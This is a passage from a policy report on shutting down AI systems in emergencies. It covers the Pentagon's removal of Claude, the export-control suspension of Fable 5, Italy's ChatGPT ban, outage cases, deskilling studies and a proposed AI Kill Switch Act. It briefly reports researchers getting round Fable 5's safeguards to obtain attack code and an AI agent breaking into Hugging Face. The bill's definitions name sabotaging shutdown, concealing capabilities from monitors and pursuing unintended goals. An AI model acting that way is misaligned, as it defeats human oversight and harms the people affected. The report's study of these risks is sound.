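The war therefore made it easier for the government to remove Claude. Judges who defer to the executive in wartime may support whatever it decides, although critics of emergency powers usually worry that judges will let officials keep something because of a crisis. If Hegseth had instead carried out his other threat and used the Defense Production Act to keep Claude, his lawyers could have made much the same argument about the conflict.

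On 27 August Lin issued her final ruling in the California case, largely in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had shown no urgency that justified acting without a hearing. She also doubted that officials truly feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here", referring to a possible contract. A week after Lin's ruling, a senior Pentagon official nevertheless reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

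The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In the majority's view, a company can be a supply chain risk without hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). CCIA fears that ordinary licence terms could now get a supplier blacklisted.

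Two weeks before that decision, judges of the same court had ruled against the energy secretary's emergency order for the Campbell coal plant. The two cases involved different laws and different kinds of emergency. The energy secretary had relied on a forecast shortage, while the Pentagon was asking for deference on national security during a war.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision left American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because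 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory for Anthropic might not bring Claude back, since Lin accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The government's case for the designation relied partly on the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, a claim Michael made in the four-page memo that justified the decision. The California court found no evidence for it. Anthropic gave the model to the department or its contractors, who ran and tested it themselves, after which the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" the copy in use. The government did not rebut this account, and by August it had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door.

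The D.C. Circuit was more concerned in April about later versions. The department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, and the company trained its own safeguards into each one. The two courts' points can both be correct, because Anthropic had no off switch for the copy the military was running but could have refused to supply the next version or trained it to behave differently.

A dispute with a supplier in this position would not suddenly cut off the military's access to the model. If Anthropic had withdrawn in March, the military could probably have kept running its existing copy, at least technically, while the model gradually fell behind its rivals. Commanders would have had months to arrange a replacement. That dependence is much less serious than what Michael feared after the Venezuela raid, but his other worry, that the model might refuse an order because of its training,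 would have remained.

### The Minab school strike

According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), an American strike during the war hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time.

Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Sankar has also rejected the idea that AI picks targets, saying that software helps people in the targeting process. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part Claude had played, if any. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside the government could check these accounts against its evidence.

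The strike does not appear to have paused the use of either Maven or Claude. It also cannot explain the decision to remove Claude, because Trump ordered the removal the day before the war began. Officials who defended the removal spoke about Anthropic's limits and its trustworthiness, and did not claim that the model had made targeting mistakes.

If AI did contribute to the deaths, replacing the model may not have fixed the problem. A new model given the same outdated intelligence could produce the same error, and hurried staff could trust it just as readily. To deal with that danger, the military would have had to suspend the system or change how people used it, and there is no public sign that it did either.

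### A replacement that the government wanted

The war did not prevent Claude's removal, and it is hard to tell how much the fighting delayed it. Trump announced the six-month phase-out before the first strike on Iran, so its length was not a response to the fighting, although officials may have had the coming attack in mind. A department with Claude in so many systems would probably have needed several months in peacetime too. The clearest sign of a wartime delay is Stanley's estimate that work on replacing the tools in use in Iran could not begin for more than a month.

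The removal was easier because the government fighting the war ordered it. Hegseth could weigh the risk of a changeover against his reasons for removing Claude, and every official who might have blocked the removal worked for him or the president. A safety regulator or a court that ordered the same removal would have faced a reluctant military, and the D.C. Circuit's order in April suggests that judges would have hesitated to insist on it.

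Rival companies also made the removal easier. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the ban, and xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms. In the 30-month example, removal becomes harder during a crisis because dependence grows. Here, some staff were building more on Claude, but the arrival of approved competitors made it easier to replace. The war may have sped up their arrival, because officials who had just discovered their dependence on one supplier had an urgent reason to find others. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since another company's model might have overtaken it.

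Having several suppliers would help little if the military had to withdraw language models from Maven altogether, for example because of a fault they all shared. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. These are Palantir's figures and may overstate its product's benefits. If they are roughly right, planning 1,000 strikes every day by the old method would take 700 people, working in 14 parallel teams of 50. With fewer planners, the military would have to strike far fewer targets.

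## Sudden withdrawals: what happened when AI and software services stopped

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. In the middle of that period, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in less than five hours. Abrupt stops like this are useful evidence of how well users manage unprepared, because users do not choose the timing. People who give up a system voluntarily have often found an alternative first.

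### An order about foreigners that cut off everyone

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack.

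The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter also threatened the company with prosecution. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

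*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), includes a log from a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. The error message included instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the directive did not cover.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment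 to China.

The department did not need a declared emergency because its export rules rest on a permanent law that Congress passed in 2018. For the previous 17 years, the rules had depended on a national emergency that presidents renewed every year.

It is doubtful whether the rules cover access to a chatbot. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or source code, and that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is probably that a foreign company could train its own model on many of Fable 5's answers. The essay responds that the rules let companies share a program's machine-readable code with foreigners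 in the United States, even though an expert could, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it.

The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but its controls applied to foreigners of every nationality. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Such a short-lived order can easily end before a court rules on it.

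### Was the danger real?

Officials treated the model as the danger, so this was closer to an emergency caused by the system than one caused by outside events. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying it had tested several older and rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, switching off Fable 5 removed little risk. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

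Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government assesses frontier models independently, and that such letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the concern.

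Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already sent a letter asking what evidence the department used, who would decide when to restore access, and whether anyone had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

### Who lost what

There is little evidence of harm to users. According to Maldonado's opinion article *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. The article names no hospital and describes no delayed treatment. The congressional letter mentions health care and critical infrastructure only as sectors that increasingly use advanced AI.

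Cyber defenders may have lost more. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds vulnerabilities better than any other model, so its users would have had no equal substitute. But the order did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April.

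Among companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software, Greenberg Traurig was particularly concerned about those whose programs automatically adopt the newest model, since they might not know they were using Fable 5. The firm advised companies to check, before switching to another model, that it complied with their contracts and data rules and met their testing requirements.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what users lost. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the effect on Anthropic's value. Its pessimistic forecast recovered from about $627 billion towards $720 billion once the controls ended, while its middle forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. These forecasts of the supplier's value don't measure what a hospital or a bank lost.

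The main reason for caution about this case is that the models were so new. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but few organisations could have come to depend on it in three days, and its predecessors remained available. The case is good evidence that a supplier can stop a hosted model within hours, but very weak evidence about stopping a model that people have built their work around for years.

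### A different model came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a limited group of American organisations, roughly 100 according to Maldonado, to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for about 19 days.

The restored Fable 5 had a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often and sends them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found the model worse than before, with basic biology questions blocked as well. An organisation that used such a model for critical work would need to test it again before relying on it, so its interruption could last longer than the official one.

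Maldonado argues that the partial return proves a narrower order was possible from the start. That is convincing for Mythos 5, whose few users Anthropic already knew, but less so for Fable 5, because Anthropic would have had to verify the nationality of a very large number of users.

Using more than one supplier might not have helped customers who needed the newest models, because one government can restrict several American suppliers at once. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

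### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The data from Italy are better, because its ban on ChatGPT lasted four weeks and economists could compare Italian programmers with programmers in neighbouring countries. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, and restored it on 28 April after addressing the authority's concerns.

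In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT using data on more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They measured how much Italian users' activity changed between the four working days before the ban and the four after it, then subtracted the change in the other three countries. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

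They found no significant overall effect on output. About 23 percent of users produced some output on a typical day, and the estimate rules out a fall of more than about 4 percent in that share. But Italians became roughly a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or outstanding task).

Less experienced users, identified by their newer GitHub accounts, became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, but the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing these users down, though they cannot rule out that the tool was merely a distraction.

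*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of this research, reported a much larger effect, a fall in output of about 50 percent for two working days. That figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell from about 2.4 percent to 1.2 percent, while broader measures of their output did not change significantly. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50 percent figure is a poor guide to the ban's effect.

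A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT moderately reduced developers' productivity, by 6.4 percent on a measure that combined new projects, code changes and proposals for changes. Their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 percent.

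The two studies' results for beginners conflict, since Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced developers lost the most productivity. The difference in length may explain part of this, because a beginner could finish work already under way in the first few days but start less over a month. Both studies average over everyone on GitHub, including people who had never used ChatGPT, so regular users probably lost more than 6.4 percent.

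### Getting round the ban, or putting work off

Many Italians tried to keep using ChatGPT, some through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban and subsided over the next three. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not tell how many people got back to ChatGPT with these tools, which many employers prohibit on work computers. Bonabi and colleagues concluded that workarounds had little effect on their results. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available during the ban.

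Workarounds make a ban less disruptive for users but also less effective. If a grid operator withdrew an AI tool because it was unsafe, engineers might consult a similar one on their phones, and managers would have even less control over that one.

A stop can also seem less disruptive than it is when people postpone work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without language models for four working days. Participants went back to search engines, asked other people for help and sometimes accepted lower quality. Some waited, including one who said of the tasks she had put off, "I should start with them now that the study is over."

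This was a voluntary exercise with a known end date, and it probably attracted people who could manage a slow week. One student said a coding assignment would have kept her from taking part. Still, the exercise helps explain why short stops can look harmless in output data. Hospitals cannot postpone most emergencies, nor can grid operators postpone the next hour's schedule.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

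Failures of ordinary software give a better idea of what happens when a deeply embedded system stops. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million of them, less than 1 percent of the total. But many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Most of the computers that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff often had to restart each one in a special mode and delete a file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 percent of the affected systems were working again by 25 July and about 99 percent by 29 July.

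The insurer Parametrix estimated, using a model rather than the companies' accounts, that the largest 500 American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Jeffrey Tully and colleagues later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could examine. In England, many family doctors lost access to their patients' records and went back to pen and paper.

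The airlines can be compared unusually closely because the same fault hit several of them on the same morning. Most large American carriers were near normal within two or three days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at around $500 million. After Delta's computers came back, its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the changes, so the airline struggled to match crews with planes. Delta blamed CrowdStrike for its losses, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's own systems and response. Whoever was right, the original fault alone cannot explain why Delta took longer to recover than its rivals.

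### The air-traffic fault of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 a flood of data overwhelmed part of the network that carries radar and radio signals for American air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and let them resume at 8:15 p.m. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that the fault disrupted 17 of the FAA's 22 main en-route control centres.

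The FAA fell back on handling fewer planes. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and all landed safely because controllers still had some radar and radio. Medical, police and military flights continued. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the fault, and some passengers still faced delays and cancellations on Sunday, two days later.

The cause was still uncertain on 16 November. *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) cites sources who said a network update had led to a reboot and a crash. *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that investigators were also considering user error and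 a mistake during installation. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two sites where the excess traffic appeared, and the network recovered when the contractor blocked both sites. If the installation caused the failure, the accident illustrates why an operator might avoid replacing a critical system in an emergency.

### What determined the cost

| Event | Length of the stop | Fallback | Recovery |
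|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | About four weeks | Other AI tools, VPNs, work without AI | Access restored on 28 April |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update live for 78 minutes; many computers down for hours or days | Pen and paper, cancelled services | 97 percent of systems within six days |
| Fable 5, 2026 | About 19 days | Opus 4.8 and rival models | Restored a day after the controls ended, with a stricter filter |
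| Air-traffic network, 2026 | Under five hours | Fewer flights, with the remaining radar and radio | Departures resumed that evening; some disruption two days later |

The length of an interruption is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Nineteen days without Fable 5 produced no measured loss for users, while a few hours without a normal air-traffic network disrupted thousands of flights. The air-traffic network does far more essential work, so the comparison does not show that losing an AI model generally does little harm. Having a substitute also seems to matter a great deal, since Fable 5's users could switch to a slightly older model within minutes, while there was no second national air-traffic network to use.

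The two software failures also suggest that disruption continues after a stop ends. Planes and crews were in the wrong places, and technicians had to repair computers one at a time. A regulator estimating the disruption from suspending an AI scheduling tool for an afternoon would therefore need to include the days afterwards.

None of these events involved the sudden loss of an AI system that an essential service had used for years and could not quickly replace. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy's ban began, and Fable 5 was three days old when it was withdrawn. Organisations have since built AI much further into their work, so a ban like Italy's could be considerably more disruptive today. Users in all four events could also reasonably expect the service to return, so it made sense to wait. After a permanent withdrawal, they would have to find another way to do the work.

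## Experiments and drills: whether people can still do the work without the system

An official can order an AI system shut off in a minute, but people then have to do its work. That can fail if staff have lost the skill, the skilled staff have left, or nobody kept the necessary equipment. Researchers have measured the loss of skill directly, mostly among doctors. The evidence on departed staff and missing equipment comes mainly from individual cases.

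### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known study of skill loss from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark anything suspicious in the video. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it for only some patients. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the tool's introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

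Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

A before-and-after comparison like this cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed between autumn and winter. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports that some experts suspected fatigue, because the total number of procedures had risen. The later patients also included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but that should have raised detection. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had recorded, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI arrived. But they did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether the later patients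 who had a colonoscopy without AI were selected at random. If doctors tended to use the tool on patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, detection without it would fall even if no doctor had lost any skill.

Other results from the study are hard to reconcile with a simple loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas per patient barely changed. With the AI switched on, according to eWeek, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost more skill than the tool could make up for, or something else had lowered detection in every examination. A comparison group of doctors who never received the tool would have helped show which.

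Budzyń and two co-authors later said in a reply that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses. The journal printed the reply beside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in Budzyń's study and classed it as an early signal.

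### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial comes closest to replicating the Polish study. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. This resembles a shutdown more closely than the Polish study does, because the Polish doctors kept using AI on other patients.

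The table gives the share of patients in whom doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it, but the trial cannot rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to roughly 23 percent, a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. The tool had not helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

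*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also found no decline in unassisted detection over three years at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss, if real, might fade once doctors stop using AI altogether. That would be reassuring for a hospital planning a withdrawal, but less so in an emergency, when the first few weeks could matter most.

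Good results with a tool do not show that staff could manage without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at hospitals that received an AI tool and fell slightly at the others. An accompanying editorial warned that the tool could hide trainees' weaknesses until someone took it away.

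### Learning a skill with AI

The doctors in the Polish study had learned their skill long before AI arrived, but new staff might never learn it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this by asking 52 mostly junior software engineers to write code with a programming library they did not know. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored much lower.

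Anthropic, which sells such assistants, reports in its account of the trial that the AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest for debugging, or working out why code fails. People who asked the assistant for explanations scored better than those who let it do the work, but participants chose their own approach, and some of these groups had only two or three members. The quiz came just after the task, so it did not measure what people would remember a year later.

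Liu, Christian and colleagues ran larger randomised trials with paid online volunteers for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In two of them, people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The assistant disappeared without warning for the last three problems. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could request AI help partway through.

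| Study | Measure, without AI | Had used AI | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Liu and colleagues, first trial (305 people) | Problems solved | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second trial (585 people) | Problems solved | 71% | 77% |
| *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* | Correct answers per minute | 3.42 | 3.86 |

The second fraction trial is more reliable than the first because it tested people before anyone had AI. In the first trial, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants could pass by copying the AI's answers. The gap shrank from 17 points in the first trial to 6 in the second. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget arithmetic. More plausibly, people missed some practice and lost patience. Their pay also did not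 depend on their answers, whereas a grid engineer in a blackout would have a strong reason to keep trying.

The puzzle study is weaker evidence of harm, because people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask for help. However, it also found that people later did worse alone than one would predict from their results with AI. A manager who watches engineers approve good AI schedules could likewise overestimate the engineers' ability to write one themselves.

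Learning with AI has left people worse at a task in some experiments and better in others. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a school mathematics experiment in which unrestricted AI help reduced pupils' later performance without it, while an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm. He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training with AI improved lung cancer diagnosis among 336 medical students. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. *Effectiveness of traditional, artificial intelligence-assisted, and virtual reality training modalities* reports a randomised trial of heart ultrasound training in which half of the trainees taught with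 AI passed their first test, compared with 82 percent of those taught conventionally. At a later test, the pass rates were 18 and 36 percent respectively.

### Pilots and control rooms

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to control the plane by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots and found that those with less recent practice flew less accurately by hand. Neither study randomly assigned pilots to different amounts of automation, so other differences between the pilots may have contributed to the results.

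Writing a grid schedule is more like the pilots' mental tasks than like steering. No published trial seems to have taken an AI tool away from control-room staff and measured how well they cope. The studies of doctors and pilots also don't give a monthly rate of skill loss, which is needed to apply the 30-month example to a real grid.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over control computers at three Ukrainian regional electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to substations, so control-room staff could not simply close the breakers remotely.

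The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. Their control centres were still not fully working more than two months later. In the meantime, staff had to do by hand some of the work that their computers normally did.

US Senators Angus King and Jim Risch concluded that Ukraine's reliance on manual technology had limited the damage. In 2019, Congress adopted their proposal for a pilot programme to study whether simpler or manually operated controls could protect the most important parts of the American grid.

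A more automated grid might recover more slowly because its owner may employ fewer field crews, those crews may have had less practice, and some of its equipment may not work properly without its control software. This is an inference from how such grids operate, since no comparable attack has tested it. But such a grid might also have better spare equipment and be able to isolate a fault faster.

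The Ukrainian crews also had a relatively simple job, because the attackers left the power lines and power stations largely undamaged. Engineers who lost an AI scheduling tool would have to keep producing new schedules for as long as it was off. The Ukrainian case is therefore good evidence for keeping manual switches and people who can reach them, but weaker evidence that people could take over a complex planning task.

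### When the staff or the equipment has gone

Skill tests include only current staff, so they can miss a shortage of skilled people. In April 2020, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because unemployment claims had overwhelmed the state's old computers and the state was short of people who could maintain them.

The US Coast Guard shut down Loran-C, a network of radio navigation beacons, in 2010 because ships and aircraft had largely moved to satellite navigation. In 2018, Congress worried that satellite signals were too easy to disrupt and told the transportation department to set up a land-based backup for their timing signals by the end of 2020. The department missed the deadline. In 2006, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars, but it resumed lessons in 2015. The skill was easier to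 bring back than the radio network, although the Navy had time to teach it and was not responding to a sudden failure.

These cases show that staff and equipment can disappear, but not how often they do after an organisation adopts AI. An operator could assess its own fallback without an experiment by counting the engineers on each shift who have written a schedule by hand in the past year and checking whether the old software still runs on today's data.

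### What drills and official guidance cover

The industry's security information centre has run GridEx, the largest grid exercise in North America, every two years since 2011. Staff at hundreds of organisations respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks, usually from their own workplaces, while executives and officials discuss a severe scenario separately. The exercise tests whether people know their plans and can coordinate. Nobody switches off a live control system, so GridEx provides little evidence of whether staff could run the grid without one.

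Other tests come closer to showing whether people can do the work without the system. In November 2018 the US defence research agency DARPA had crews restart real grid equipment on Plum Island, New York, while a team attacked their computers. American reliability standards require the organisations that control the main grid to hold a yearly test of their plans for losing a control centre, and to run the backup for at least two continuous hours. But if the main and backup centres used the same AI scheduling tool, an operator could pass this test without anyone writing a schedule by hand.

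CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, with security agencies from five other countries, published guidance in December 2025 for operators who add AI to industrial control systems. It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage. The guidance asks operators to:

- set performance thresholds below which they return to a system without AI;
- build in a way to revert to manual control or traditional automation;
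- include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their emergency procedures;
- train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear;
- negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features themselves.

The guidance is voluntary and leaves operators to decide how often staff should practise. It also accepts traditional automation as a fallback, which would be enough if only the AI failed, but not in an attack like the one in Ukraine, which disabled ordinary control systems. For hospitals, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

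### Would officials give the order?

A working fallback is of little help if officials hesitate too long to use it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks.

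The officials had not agreed in advance what would count as a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was and had to rely on its developer. In the scenario, the government had publicly funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake and harming a national asset. In the second round, a rival model with similar abilities appeared that anyone could download, so ordering the developer to shut down FlowGPT would have done much less good.

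Shamir and colleagues do not list willingness to order a shutdown among the main issues the officials discussed, so the exercises are only indirect evidence on that question. Other exercises have focused on different dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on another series by the research organisation RAND, proposed better disease surveillance and intelligence gathering. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes an American exercise on how AI could disrupt emergency services.

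The European officials found it hard to act against FlowGPT even though the crisis was about criminal misuse, not about public services losing access to it. They would probably have hesitated longer if their hospitals had been using it and nobody could tell them whether staff could manage without it.

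## Proposals for shutdown authority that holds during a crisis

In 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed powers to order AI systems shut down in an emergency. Older ideas from constitutional law, banking and the electricity industry deal with other parts of the problem, such as how long an exception to the rules can last and how an organisation prepares to leave a supplier.

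### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill on shutting down the most powerful AI systems. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to others, through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A grid operator that only uses the system would have no duties under the bill.

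Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to write rules for these companies. The rules would require each company to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Companies would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside testing:

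- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure.

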